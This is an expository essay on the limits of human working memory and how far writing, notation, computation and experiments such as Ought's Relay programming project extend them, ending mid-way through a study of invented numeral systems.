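# Writing, notation and computers as remedies for the limits of human working memory

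## Working memory and the claim that tools remove its limits

Working memory is the store in which a person holds and manipulates information for a few seconds while thinking. Its capacity is small in everybody, and people have long worked around it by writing things down and inventing compact notation. Since the 1940s they have also handed long calculations to electronic computers. Some philosophers and scientists conclude that a person with these tools has no fixed limit on what they can work out or understand. Whether that follows depends on what sort of limit working memory is and which parts of thinking the tools take over.

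Most people can read a seven-digit telephone number such as 4917382 once and repeat it in order. Saying it backwards (2837194) is harder, because they have to remember the whole string while picking digits off the end, and they tend to lose the middle ones. The task is easy with the number written down. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer*, define working memory as the capacity to store and manipulate information for a short time, and they note that backward recall draws on control processes as well as storage. Older work mostly measured storage alone, under the names "short-term memory" and "immediate memory".

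### Seven items, or four

The famous number seven comes from the Harvard psychologist George Miller. His paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) compared two kinds of experiment that both seemed to give that number.

In one kind, a person has to recognise a single thing. Pollack played listeners tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second and asked them to name each tone with a numeral. They never confused two or three tones, rarely confused four, and often went wrong with five or more. However many tones Pollack used, up to 14, the listeners' answers carried no more than about 2.5 bits of information, which is enough to tell about six tones apart. (One bit settles a choice between two equally likely alternatives, and each further bit doubles the number of alternatives.)

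The other kind of experiment tests memory. Hayes read out lists at one item per second and had people repeat them. If memory were limited to a fixed amount of information, as recognition seems to be, the length of list people could repeat would depend heavily on how much information each item carried. Seven decimal digits at 3.3 bits each come to 23 bits, so people who can repeat seven decimal digits should manage 23 binary digits, but only two or three words drawn from a list of a thousand, which carry about 10 bits each. Hayes's subjects managed about nine binary digits and about five words. Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a roughly constant number of items, which he called "chunks", more or less regardless of how much information each one carries. He suspected that the appearance of seven in both kinds of experiment was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

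A chunk is a group of items that long-term memory lets a person treat as one item in working memory. If the limit is on the number of chunks, a person can hold more by making each chunk bigger, as Miller showed with a demonstration by Sidney Smith. Nobody in the experiment could repeat the eighteen binary digits 101000100111001110 after one hearing. Split into threes (101, 000, 100, 111, 001, 110), with each triple replaced by its base-eight digit, they become 504716. Six digits are easy to remember, and anyone who knows the code can turn them back into the original eighteen. Smith taught codes of this sort to twenty people for five or ten minutes. Everyone's span for binary digits increased, but by less than the larger chunks should have allowed, apparently because they were still slow at translating and lost the next group while working on the last. Smith then practised until his own translation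 was nearly automatic, and reached about 40 binary digits.

Seven turned out to be too high an estimate of the store itself, because rehearsing and grouping items lets people recall more. Someone who murmurs a phone number in groups of three and four is holding a few groups rather than seven separate digits. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, gathered experiments in which people had little chance to rehearse or group. Some showed more characters than anyone could rehearse before the array faded. Others had subjects repeat a single word while the list went by, which blocks silent rehearsal. Others looked for the set size at which answers suddenly became slower and less accurate. Across these methods, capacity was three to five chunks, with an average of about four. Cowan's later summary, *The Magical Mystery Four*, gives the same range of three to five meaningful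 items for young adults.

Cowan defines a chunk as a collection of concepts that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with other concepts in use. He gives the example of the string "fbicbsibmirs". Someone who doesn't see the pattern has twelve separate letters to remember, which is too many to hold, but someone who recognizes FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four chunks, which just fit in working memory.

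Few of the studies that Cowan reviewed for his estimate checked directly whether people were chunking. He inferred from the design of each task that they were not, and his case rests on how closely the resulting numbers agree. He also lists seven rival views. One is that the limit is one of time rather than number. Another, which he allows may be the default view, is that each task has its own limit and there is no general figure. The disagreement is about what causes the limit and whether one number describes it. Under all of these views, an ordinary person cannot repeat twenty unrelated words after one hearing.

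Digit lists are a poor test of reasoning, where the difficulty is usually to see how several things affect each other. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. If fertiliser raises a crop's yield only in wet soil, that is a two-way interaction. If this holds for wheat but not for barley, the interaction is three-way, and if the contrast between wheat and barley appears only in warm years, it is four-way. Nobody can interpret such a pattern correctly by taking the variables one at a time, and Halford's team chose the task because it leaves little room for breaking the problem into smaller ones. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on a five-way interaction people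 did no better than chance. The team concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what humans can process. According to a summary from the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, confidence fell along with performance, and an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of the task, leave something out, and make the wrong decision.

The graphs displayed the data, so the participants did not have to remember it, but they still failed to relate the variables. This result is a bigger problem than any digit-span measurement for the claim that writing on paper overcomes the limits of working memory. However, the experiment was designed to prevent participants from breaking the problem into parts, as people normally do with hard problems, and it does not show how many real problems cannot be broken up this way.

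### The student who could repeat 80 digits

The best evidence of how far chunking can go comes from Steve Faloon, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) reported in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* that he raised his digit span from 7 to 79 with more than 230 hours of practice. Faloon was the paper's third author, and Ericsson recalls in *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* (Nautilus) that he was about as typical an undergraduate as the researchers could have hoped to find.

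Chase and Ericsson (1980) give the fuller account in *Skilled Memory*, where they call the student "SF". He came in for about an hour a day, two to five days a week, for over two years. An experimenter read him random digits at one per second, and he repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he was correct and one digit shorter if he made a mistake. After each trial he described what had gone through his mind.

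For the first four days, one participant in a digit-span study repeated the digits to himself, as people usually do, and on the fourth day he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his span jumped by four standard deviations, and he reported a memory technique for the first time. He was a good long-distance runner and had begun to code groups of digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he added ages and dates for digits that didn't make a plausible time. For example, 896 was a very old man of 89.6, and 1943 was near the end of the Second World War. After a hundred sessions he was coding 95% of what he heard, and by the end his span was about 80 digits.

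Chase and Ericsson tested whether their subject's digit span depended on turning digits into running times. When they gave him lists designed to prevent this, his span on the opening trials fell almost to its original level. Over the whole session it fell by only 20%, because he soon found ways to turn these lists into times too. When the lists consisted entirely of running times, his span rose by 27%, from 15.3 digits to 19.5.

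The trained subject's working memory does not seem to have grown. After he had practiced with digits for three months, researchers tested him on consonants, and he could repeat about six, like anybody else. His coded groups were almost always three or four digits long and never longer than five. He could keep only three or four groups in order, so he sorted them into larger groups. He had stored the digits in long-term memory. After a session he could recite over 90% of its digits, whereas an ordinary subject remembers virtually none. When he had to quickly recite the alphabet for twenty seconds between hearing a list and repeating it, he forgot little more than the last group.

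Ericsson, Chase and Faloon concluded that, with the right system, there is "seemingly no limit to memory performance with practice". Chase and Ericsson later proposed that working memory itself expands with skill, because experts can retrieve what they know from long-term memory quickly enough to use it during a task. If "working memory" means the small store, it is simpler to say that the store stayed the same size and the student learned to keep pointers to long-term memory in it. The disagreement is mostly about words. On either description, the gain is limited to the domain the person has practised.

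SF was only one person, but two students in a 1929 experiment reached 14 digits after about 50 hours of practice, and SF's early progress was much like theirs. Chess players develop the same kind of ability without setting out to. A master who sees a position for five seconds can put back nearly all 32 pieces, while a novice can place three or four. Expertise is therefore a way around the limit that needs no equipment, but it takes a few hundred hours or more of practice in each subject.

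### Training the store

Another possible remedy is to enlarge working memory by exercising it, and many companies have sold programmes that promise to do this. *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* (Syed, Lum and colleagues, 2024) combined six meta-analyses of randomised trials of computerised memory exercises, mindfulness, video games and physical activity. People who trained scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than people who did not (0.335, 95% confidence interval 0.223 to 0.447). If the scores follow a normal curve, the average trainee scored higher than about 63% of the control group. No kind of training did better than the others. Syed and colleagues call the effect small and suspect that it makes little difference in everyday life.

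Even this may overstate the benefits of working memory training. Reviews have disagreed for years, and *Can we enhance working memory?* attributes part of the disagreement to how researchers measure success. Several reviews counted untrained variants of the training exercise as tests of working memory, so people who had only got better at the exercise appeared to have better memories. Results are worse for abilities less like the exercise. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) reviewed 87 publications in *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* and found no improvement in intelligence or in other such abilities, including reading comprehension and arithmetic. Fu and colleagues, who published an analysis of 55 studies and 3,492 people in September 2026, start from the premise that training has limited benefits for other tasks. They ask whether practice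 at constantly updating a list improves plain recall more than practice at plain recall improves updating.

This is the same pattern as the runner's consonants. People get better at what they practise, and the store underneath hardly moves.

### Deutsch's argument

The remaining option is to move the work out of the head. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for using an action or an object to reduce what one must remember or work out. An external memory is any store outside the head that a person can write to and read back. Few people doubt that offloading helps. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computation, makes the stronger claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that it removes the limit altogether.

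Deutsch is answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that human brains may be unable to understand parts of reality, just as a chimpanzee's brain cannot understand quantum theory. Deutsch argues that if the missing capacity is "mere computational speed and amount of memory", computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If it is something that no amount of automation could supply, he thinks Rees is in effect claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch equates with belief in the supernatural.

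A theorem supports the half of the argument about speed and memory. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads one symbol on a tape, looks up a rule, writes a symbol and moves one place along. He showed that a single machine of this kind, with the right instructions on its tape, can carry out any computation that any other such machine can, and nobody has since found a computer that can compute something it cannot. A person with a pencil, a rule book and enough paper can do everything the machine does. At each step they need to keep in mind only the current symbol and their place in the rules, which is well within the limit of four chunks. A larger working memory would therefore reduce the steps and paper a computation takes, but it would not make any new computation possible.

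Deutsch claims that people are universal explainers, who can in principle create any explanation that anyone could. He does not equate explaining with computing, although critics sometimes read him that way, and his claim does not follow from Turing's theorem. A universal computer runs whatever program someone supplies, while an explainer has to come up with the explanation, and it seems possible for a mind to be good at that and still limited. Deutsch relies instead on the other half of his dilemma, that denying the claim means calling the world inexplicable. But Rees could reply that everything has an explanation and that some explanations are beyond human understanding.

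### Three meanings of "unbounded"

Part of the trouble is that "a person with tools is unbounded" can mean three different things.

1. Unbounded in principle: given as much time and paper as they like, the person and the tools could carry out any computation at all.
2. Unbounded in the time available: they could finish it soon enough for the answer to be of use.
3. Unbounded in comprehension: the person could comprehend the result, that is, explain why it holds, see what follows from it, and notice errors in it without running the tool again.

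Turing's theorem supports the claim in principle. It assumes an endless tape, which no real brain or machine has, but people can make more paper when they run out, so this limit matters only if the universe runs out of material.

A person with a pencil can in principle carry out the same computations as a computer, but for most purposes the difference in speed matters. Someone who does one elementary step per second, eight hours a day, every day, gets through about ten million steps a year. At that rate, a computation of a trillion steps would take about 95,000 years, while a computer that does a billion steps per second would finish it in 17 minutes. Some computations are too long for the computer as well. Checking 2<sup>100</sup> cases one by one, at a billion per second, would take it about 40 trillion years.

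People can carry out a procedure or look up a correct theory without understanding it. Plenty of schoolchildren, for example, do long division correctly for years but could not say why it works. Deutsch needs the claim about comprehension to answer Rees, who was talking about what people could understand.

There are two objections to the claim that tools remove the limits of working memory. The first is that a large enough difference in speed and memory becomes a difference in kind, so someone who can relate only four things at once may never see a pattern that someone with a larger working memory sees directly, however much they write down. The second is that carrying out a computation is not the same as comprehending it, since a clerk who applies every rule correctly may have no idea what the answer is about. A defender of the extended mind thesis, the claim that a notebook can be part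 of a person's mind when it plays the right role in their thinking, might reply that we should not look for comprehension in the clerk alone.

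## How writing keeps intermediate results outside the head

The simplest way to reduce the load on working memory is to write things down. Someone who calculates on paper records each intermediate result as soon as they have it, and can then ignore it until they need it again.

### Multiplying 47 by 68

The usual school method multiplies 47 by 8, multiplies it again by 60, and adds the two results.

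1. 7 × 8 = 56. Keep the 6 and carry the 5.
2. 4 × 8 = 32, and the carried 5 makes 37. The first row is 376.
3. 7 × 6 = 42. Keep the 2 and carry the 4.
4. 4 × 6 = 24, and the carried 4 makes 28. The 6 in 68 stands for 60, so the second row is 2820.
5. Add the rows from the right: 6 + 0 = 6, 7 + 2 = 9, 3 + 8 = 11 (keep 1, carry 1), 2 + 1 = 3. The answer is 3196.

The table shows what a person has to remember at the end of each step, apart from which step comes next.

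| After step | Without paper | With paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47, 68, the 6 just found, the carried 5 | the carried 5 |
| 2 | 47, the 6 of 68, 376 | nothing |
| 3 | the 4 of 47, the 6 of 68, 376, the 2 just found, the carried 4 | the carried 4 |
| 4 | 376, 2820 | nothing |
| 5 | 3196 | nothing |

Multiplying 47 by 68 without paper is hardest after step 3, multiplying 6 by 7, when the person has five things to remember even if they can treat 376 as a single chunk. Most people can hold about four. Two of the five are the digit 4, one from 47 and one a carry, so they are easy to mix up. The person also has to remember 376 the whole time they are working out 2820, although they don't use it in that calculation.

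For each single-digit multiplication on paper, the person looks at two digits, remembers one carry, which is never more than 8, and keeps their place on the page, however long the numbers are. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a hundred of these steps and produces ten rows of ten or eleven digits each, which hardly anybody could hold in their head.

People who are good at mental arithmetic choose methods that leave less to remember. To multiply 47 by 68, they might work out 47 × 70 = 3290 and subtract 47 × 2 = 94. They then have to remember only 3290 while they double 47.

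A stroke patient with damaged working memory described on an online forum what it was like to lose the ability to hold intermediate results. The patient could still handle simple problems but could not follow one with a second level of indirection. About two weeks into recovery, the patient reinvented the idea of a list and suddenly felt enormously cleverer. This is one person's recollection, without measurements, and working memory was also recovering during this period, so it's hard to tell how much of the change came from the lists. The patient did not think lists make up for everything, and called the limits of working memory the strongest argument against Deutsch's view of people as universal explainers. People could in theory devise models of any complexity, the patient wrote, but without aids they manage only fairly simple ones.

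### Turing's human calculator

When Turing (1936) wrote *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, "computer" usually meant a person who did calculations for a living. Turing set out to describe everything such a person could do by following rules. He wrote that the justification for his definitions "lies in the fact that the human memory is necessarily limited".

He imagined the person working on squared paper, with one symbol in each square, and made these assumptions:

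- There are finitely many kinds of symbol. With infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart.
- The person can see only a limited number of squares at once, and has to look again to see more. Nobody can tell at a glance whether two rows of about sixteen nines are the same length.
- The person has finitely many states of mind. The current state and the symbols in view together settle what they do next.
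- In one step the person changes one symbol or moves their attention a short way along the paper, and may change their state of mind.
- The paper never runs out.

Turing's machine is a simplified version of a person calculating on paper, with a finite number of "conditions" in place of states of mind. One of his first examples has only five conditions and writes the sequence 001011011101111…, in which each run of ones is one longer than the last. It writes the digits on every other square of its tape and uses the squares in between for rough notes, which it can erase.

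To write the next run, the machine goes back over the previous run and puts an x beside each 1. It goes to the end of the tape and writes a 1. Then it comes back, rubs out one x, and returns to the end to write another 1, repeating this until no x is left. Finally it writes a 0. The new run has one more 1 than the previous run. After a run of a thousand 1s, the machine writes a run of 1,001, although it has no condition that stands for the number 1,000 and keeps the count only as a thousand x's on the tape.

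A person could do the same with a pencil and would need to keep in mind only which of five things they were doing. Turing pointed out that the person could also stop at any time, forget the work and come back to it later, as long as they left a note on how to continue. The note replaces the person's state of mind, and it can be short because there are only finitely many such states. Someone else could also use the note to continue the work.

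This supports only the first of the three meanings of "unbounded", unbounded in principle. Turing counted a number as computable if a machine can go on writing out its digits, and he put no limit on how many steps each digit may take. A state of mind in his sense only determines the next move, so a clerk could follow the rules of the five-condition machine for years without noticing that the runs of ones get longer. Turing also showed that there are questions no such procedure can answer, such as whether any given machine will go on printing digits forever.

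### How little has to pass from one step to the next

Turing's argument shows that the note between steps can be short, but not how short. Two later results show that, under strict conditions, a few bits are enough for a wide range of problems.

*Bounded Width Branching Programs*, Barrington's 1986 doctoral thesis at MIT, studies calculators with a tiny memory. The calculator follows a list of instructions, each of which specifies one bit of the input and two rules for changing the calculator's state, one for when the bit is 1 and one for when it is 0. The program's width is the number of possible states. A program of width five carries one of five states from each instruction to the next, which is less than three bits of information.

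Other researchers had conjectured that no program of fixed width and reasonable length could tell whether most of the bits in a row are 1. The task seems to need a running total, which for a thousand bits can be anything from 0 to 1,000. Barrington illustrated the problem with a chimpanzee that follows instructions perfectly but knows only a few symbols, sees one black or white square at a time and cannot think about large numbers. Barrington asked whether a list of instructions could lead it to count the black squares. A list that checked every possible row of squares would work, but its length would double with each extra square. Barrington proved that a far shorter list is enough, one whose length grows only as a fixed power of the number of squares.

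Five cards in a row show how this works. For each instruction, a person reads one bit and rearranges the cards in one way if it is 1 and in another way, or not at all, if it is 0. The answer is "no" if the cards end up in their original order and "yes" if they end up in one particular order in which no card is in its original place. The person therefore needs to follow only one card, which can be in only five places.

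Suppose that a sequence of instructions P rearranges the cards only if condition C is true, and Q rearranges them differently only if D is true. We then do P, do Q, undo P and undo Q. If C is false, P and its reversal do nothing, and undoing Q cancels Q. If D is false, undoing P cancels P in the same way. If both are true, the cards don't return to their original order, because the order of the rearrangements matters. Barrington found a choice of P and Q for which the four steps move all five cards. The combined sequence rearranges the cards only if C and D are both true, so it can serve as P or Q in a larger sequence. A small change to the last instruction negates the result, so that the cards move only when they previously would have stayed in place. Any logical formula can be built from "and" and "not".

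Barrington gives a short version of this proof in a comment on Fortnow's blog post *Barrington's Theorem* (2008), which describes the result as letting you count in constant space, in some sense.

The trick does not work with fewer cards, because repeatedly combining rearrangements of three or four cards in this way eventually returns every card to where it started. Barrington showed that if the program has three cards and must end in one of two fixed arrangements, the number of steps needed even to check that all the bits are 1 grows exponentially with the number of bits.

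Using so little memory takes many more steps. Each "and" uses four smaller programs, so every layer of a formula can make the program four times longer. A formula with ten layers combines up to 1,024 bits in 1,023 operations, and Barrington's construction turns it into as many as 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, instructions. At one instruction a second for eight hours a day, these would take about 36 days. At the same speed, a person with a scrap of paper could work through the original formula in about 17 minutes, with no more than about ten partial results on the page at once. *Subquadratic Simulations of Balanced Formulae by Branching Programs* (Cai and Lipton, 1994) gives a shorter construction, which takes about 280,000 instructions for a formula of this size, or about ten eight-hour days.

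Barrington's theorem covers problems that have shallow formulas, whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. These problems include majority and whole-number multiplication, so someone following a single card could in principle find 47 × 68, using a separate program for each of the twelve binary digits of 3196. Theorists generally believe that many problems a computer can solve quickly have no such formulas, but nobody has proved it.

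The theorem also assumes that someone has prepared the right list of instructions for inputs of that length, and that the input stays in view. In the ten-layer example, the program reads each bit about a thousand times on average. The person also has to keep their place in a list of a million instructions, which takes about twenty bits in addition to the "less than three".

Cai and Furst extended the idea to a much larger class of problems: all those that a computer can solve with memory that grows as some fixed power of the input's length, however long the computer takes. One such problem is working out which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex. Vollmer summarizes their result in *A Generalized Quantifier Concept in Computational Complexity Theory*.

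Cai and Furst's scheme divides a computation among a long line of workers who all follow the same program. Each worker receives the original problem, their own number in the line and a fixed number of bits from the worker before them, and passes the same number of bits on to the next. In Vollmer's sketch of the proof, the message is one of the 120 possible arrangements of five objects, which takes seven bits. If a worker's number encodes a valid path through a branching computation, the worker finds out how that path ends, applies the corresponding rearrangement to the message and passes the result on. Otherwise, the worker passes the message on unchanged.

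The messages stay this short however large the problem is, but the line of workers gets enormously long. There is one worker for every possible number, and each number is as long as the record of a whole path. If the record took only 100 bits, there would be about 10<sup>30</sup> workers. In larger problems, each worker also takes longer to read their number and check the path it encodes. So each worker uses much more than the seven bits in the message.

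Together, the two theorems are good evidence that handing over only a little information at a time does not by itself limit what people could compute. A person with paper would do better to write down more than seven bits, because that takes fewer steps.

A long calculation can be done on much less paper than its number of steps suggests. According to Scientific American's *New Proof Dramatically Compresses Space Needed for Computation*, for nearly 50 years theorists could prove only that a computation of *t* steps needs at most roughly *t* bits of memory. The new proof lowers this limit to about the square root of *t*, times a slowly growing factor. For a trillion steps, that would be a few million bits, which would fit on a few thousand sheets of paper. Using less memory again requires a huge number of extra steps.

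### Programming in ten-minute turns

Barrington's chimpanzee follows instructions that someone else has worked out. Ought, a research organisation, tried something closer to real thinking, in which people had to work out the steps as they went and pass them on. Ought was studying "factored cognition", the idea that people could solve hard problems by breaking them into small parts that someone could solve without knowing about the whole. It was partly interested in whether capable AI systems could be built out of many such small pieces of work. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes the project, called Relay, as exploratory and short-term. The purpose of Relay was to see how people would divide up problems if the software didn't impose a method.

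*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a project led by Ben Goldhaber. Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers volunteered to work on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles solved by writing code. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways there are to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player saw only the problem. After ten minutes, they passed a shared document of notes and a code editor to a second player who had not seen the problem before. Later players did the same until someone computed the correct answer.

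The players worked for a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a problem like these. The relay teams spent an average of 72 minutes on each problem, enough for one person to solve many of them, but the time was spread very unevenly, and only 25 problems had more than five people work on them.

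These numbers do not measure how much less efficient the relay is, because nobody ran a proper comparison with people working alone. The players were also new to the format and might have improved. Goldhaber said afterwards that he had learned little about the larger question from the experiment, since the difficulty could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

The failures at the handovers are more informative. One player described opening a ten-page document of everything earlier players had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases, this player spent the whole ten minutes reading the problem and the notes. The longest chain, 41 players working on a puzzle called Pandigital Step Numbers, made a lot of progress but never fixed a mistake in one line of the code. Finding it required understanding both the puzzle and the code, which was hard to do in ten minutes.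 On another problem, the relay's answer was off by about one part in a hundred million, which Project Euler counts as unsolved.

The handovers that worked gave the next player a job that made sense on its own. In a problem about prime numbers, an earlier player had noted that they needed a fast test for whether a number is prime. The player who had found the ten-page document could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Some players began labelling their notes so that later players would know what to skip, and others spent their turns tidying the document and writing down next steps.

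The note that explains the most may not be the best one. According to the discussion under the post, participants in the study *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* could pass on only limited information to the next person about how to use a tool. Passing on a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse. The researchers speculated that the theory led people to stop experimenting too early.

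Someone who doubts that writing can replace working memory might take the relay as evidence that some problems do not split into parts that fit in short notes. A mistake in a program, for example, is often in how two parts fit together, so a person who sees only one part finds nothing wrong. People also could not interpret Halford's graphs of five interacting variables one variable at a time, even with all the data in front of them.

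A defender of the notes can reply that the theorems above guarantee a way to split up any computation in the classes they cover, so the players had simply not found it. People can share the work of finding a good division, too. One person lists three approaches, the next examines the first and writes a summary, and a later person compares the summaries. Forty inexperienced people working for ten minutes each are also a small team by the standards of most large projects.

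I think this reply works for computations but not for comprehension. If a problem depends on an idea that takes two weeks to learn, a worker who has ten minutes can carry out a step that uses it, but nobody in the chain has learned the idea. The chain might still produce the right answer, but someone would need to grasp the whole to explain why it is right or to notice that two pieces don't fit.

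The relay is also a harsher test than ordinary note-taking, because each new player started with no memory of the problem. People who return to their own notes usually remember something about why they wrote them. But one player said the relay felt a lot like coming back to a project after dropping it for a while, when bad notes make it slow and hard to work out what one had been doing.

### A trillion steps by hand

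Writing lets a person keep as many intermediate results as they like, but it does not help them produce those results any faster. Suppose someone wanted to do by hand the computation of a large language model, an AI system trained to continue text, which it produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that each token takes a trillion operations. At one operation per second, a single token would take the 95,000 years of eight-hour days worked out earlier, or about 31,700 years without breaks.

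Even this overstates a person's speed, because an operation in a language model typically multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a total, and 47 × 68 alone took ten small steps on paper. At one small step per second, a person would need more than 300,000 years to compute a single token.

With Turing's note of instructions, one generation of clerks could hand the work on to the next, so the calculation is possible in principle. Clerks could also work at the same time. If the trillion operations divided perfectly among a million people, each doing one per second without a break, and handovers took no time, they would finish one token in about twelve days. A language model works out each token from the text before it, so the clerks would have to produce the tokens one after another, and a 500-token answer would take about sixteen years.

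## How notation reduces what must be held at once

Someone with a calculation on paper still has to find what the next step needs and see how the pieces fit together. How hard that is depends on the notation. Two pages can hold the same information, but one may be far easier to use.

### A square and ten roots

In about 820, the mathematician al-Khwarizmi, who worked in Baghdad, wrote the book whose Arabic title gave algebra its name. He used no symbols and wrote even the numbers as words. One of his problems is "a square and ten roots equal thirty-nine". The root is the unknown number, and the square is that number times itself. His solution goes roughly like this:

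Half the number of roots is five, and five multiplied by itself is twenty-five. Adding this to thirty-nine gives sixty-four, whose root is eight. Subtracting five, half the number of roots, leaves three.

A student today would write x for the root. For each step, the table shows the numbers that someone following the words has to remember afterwards and the line that the student would have on the page.

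| Step | Numbers to remember, in words | Line on the page, in symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The problem | 10, 39 | x² + 10x = 39 |
| Halve the roots and square the half | 5, 25, 39 | x² + 10x + 25 = 39 + 25 |
| Add | 5, 64 | (x + 5)² = 64 |
| Take the root | 5, 8 | x + 5 = 8 |
| Subtract | 3 | x = 3 |

Three numbers are within most people's limit of about four chunks, so someone who only wants the answer can follow al-Khwarizmi's recipe without writing anything. Understanding why the method works is harder, because the reader also has to remember that 5 is half the number of roots, that adding 25 to one side means adding it to the other, and that 64 is therefore the square of the sum of the root and five. That makes about six things to remember, two of which the recipe leaves out.

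In the symbolic version, each line contains everything needed to write the next, so the reader compares two neighbouring lines and checks one change. The 5 stays inside the brackets until it is time to subtract it, whereas someone following the words has to remember it from the first step to the last. The reader of the symbols must already know that (x + 5)² equals x² + 10x + 25, but that knowledge is in long-term memory and takes up little working memory.

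Al-Khwarizmi's readers could look back at his written text as often as they liked, so it stored the problem as well as symbols do. Symbols also make it easier to notice things that nobody was looking for. If (x + 5)² is 64, then x + 5 could be −8, which gives a second answer, −13. Al-Khwarizmi did not use negative numbers, and he sorted equations of this kind into six types with separate rules. With negative numbers and letters for the coefficients, one formula covers all six.

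### Where things are on the page

Al-Khwarizmi used a drawing to justify his rule for solving "a square and ten roots equal thirty-nine". He starts with a square whose side is the unknown root and attaches a strip five units wide along each of two neighbouring sides. Each strip has an area of five roots, so the square and both strips together have an area of 39. They form a larger square with a five-by-five corner missing. Filling in that corner makes a square of area 64, whose side is 8, so the original side was 3. Nobody has to remember why 25 is added, because the drawing shows the missing corner.

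Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations informationally equivalent if everything in one can be worked out from the other, and computationally equivalent only if whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is also quick and easy to infer from the other. Al-Khwarizmi's words and his drawing are nearly informationally equivalent but far from computationally equivalent.

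Larkin and Simon illustrated the difference with a problem about three pulleys. A rope over pulley A carries a small weight at one end and helps to hold up a large weight at the other. Pulley A hangs from a second rope, which goes over pulley B and under pulley C, and pulley C also helps to hold up the large weight. The task is to find how many times heavier the large weight is if nothing moves. Finding the answer, five, takes seven short inferences, such as "this rope pulls with a force of 1, so the other end of the same rope does too".

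Larkin and Simon wrote a pulley problem as a list of 25 items, like "the first weight hangs from rope P". By their count, a solver who read through the list to find what each inference needed would have to look at 138 items in total, while keeping the latest forces in mind. They then gave each item a location, as a drawing would. The information for the next inference was now always in the same place or right beside it, and a solver who looked the wrong way found out at once, so the solver had almost nothing to search for. The solver also no longer had to remember which rope was P and which was Q.

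Two of the seven inferences accounted for 56 of the 138 items. Both require checking that no other rope supports a weight. The reader has to go through the whole list to be sure of this, but can see in a drawing that nothing else is attached.

The figure of 138 comes from a model that searches in a simple-minded way, and a person who marked up the list would look at fewer items. Larkin and Simon did not time anybody solving the problem from the text alone, but they did notice that everyone they gave it to made a sketch.

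A drawing can also contain things not mentioned in the problem. A geometry problem might specify only that a line crosses two parallel lines. The lines form eight angles, and the proof may depend on two of them. A person who draws the three lines puts all eight angles on the page without having to think of them.

A diagram helps only people who have learned how to use it. Physics teachers complain that students refuse to draw diagrams, and Larkin and Simon suspect that these students do not yet know any rules for making inferences from diagrams, so drawing one really is useless to them. Similarly, an experienced chess player sees an open file, a column of empty squares running from one side of the board towards the other, where a beginner sees only some empty squares. A diagram may also fail to group the useful information together, which is probably why some diagrams don't help anyone.

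### Roman and Arabic numerals

Number systems differ in how much of a calculation they leave on the page. Zhang and Norman (1993), in *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, broke the multiplication of two terms, such as 40 × 60, into five steps:

1. Find the power of ten in each term. Both are tens.
2. Combine the powers. Tens times tens are hundreds.
3. Find the basic values, 4 and 6.
4. Multiply them, which gives 24.
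5. Attach the power, which gives 2,400.

With Arabic numerals, the position of each digit shows its power of ten, so a person can do steps 1, 2 and 5 by looking at the page and does the other two from memory. The ancient Greeks wrote numbers with letters, and 40 × 60 was μ × ξ. The shape of μ doesn't suggest "four" or "tens", so a Greek had to do all five steps mentally. The Greek for 47 × 68 was μζ × ξη, which has as many symbols as the Arabic version but gives much less help. *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems* (Zhang and Norman, 1995) uses this split between steps done on the page and steps done mentally to explain why Arabic numerals are so special.

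These are analyses rather than experiments, and they count only the steps that the writer of the analysis thought of. Roman numerals show how much depends on the method of calculation. To add 47 and 68 in Roman numerals, write XXXXVII and LXVIII and put all the symbols together:

- L, five Xs, two Vs and five Is
- Five Is make a V, which gives L, five Xs and three Vs.
- Two Vs make an X, which gives L, six Xs and one V.
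- Five Xs make an L, which gives two Ls, one X and one V.
- Two Ls make a C, which gives CXV, or 115.

The person needs no addition table and never has to remember a carried digit, because it is written on the page. They only need to count to five.

Multiplication takes more steps in Roman numerals than in Arabic ones. XXXXVII has seven symbols and LXVIII has six, so multiplying each symbol of one by each symbol of the other takes 42 small products, where Arabic numerals need four. Each product is easy, though, and the person can write it down and forget it. Schlimm and Neth (2008), in *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices*, modelled addition and multiplication step by step in both systems. They concluded that the two are computationally similar, which many people dispute. Lengnink and Schlimm (2010), in *Learning and understanding numeral systems*, add that the Roman system has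 no limitation in principle on basic arithmetic. If so, calculating with Roman numerals was possible but slow, and the small steps may even demand less of working memory.

There is little evidence from people. Weiers, Gilmore and Inglis (2025) point out in *Learning Number Notations* that most claims about the efficiency of number systems come from analysing the systems, and that there is no direct evidence of how people once did sums with Roman numerals. They taught 204 adults an invented set of numerals. For half of the participants, each symbol kept its value wherever it stood, as X does in Roman numerals, while for the other half its value depended on its position. Participants watched the first twelve numerals appear in order sixty times, for half a second each, with no explanation of the rules. They then had to say which of two numerals was larger.

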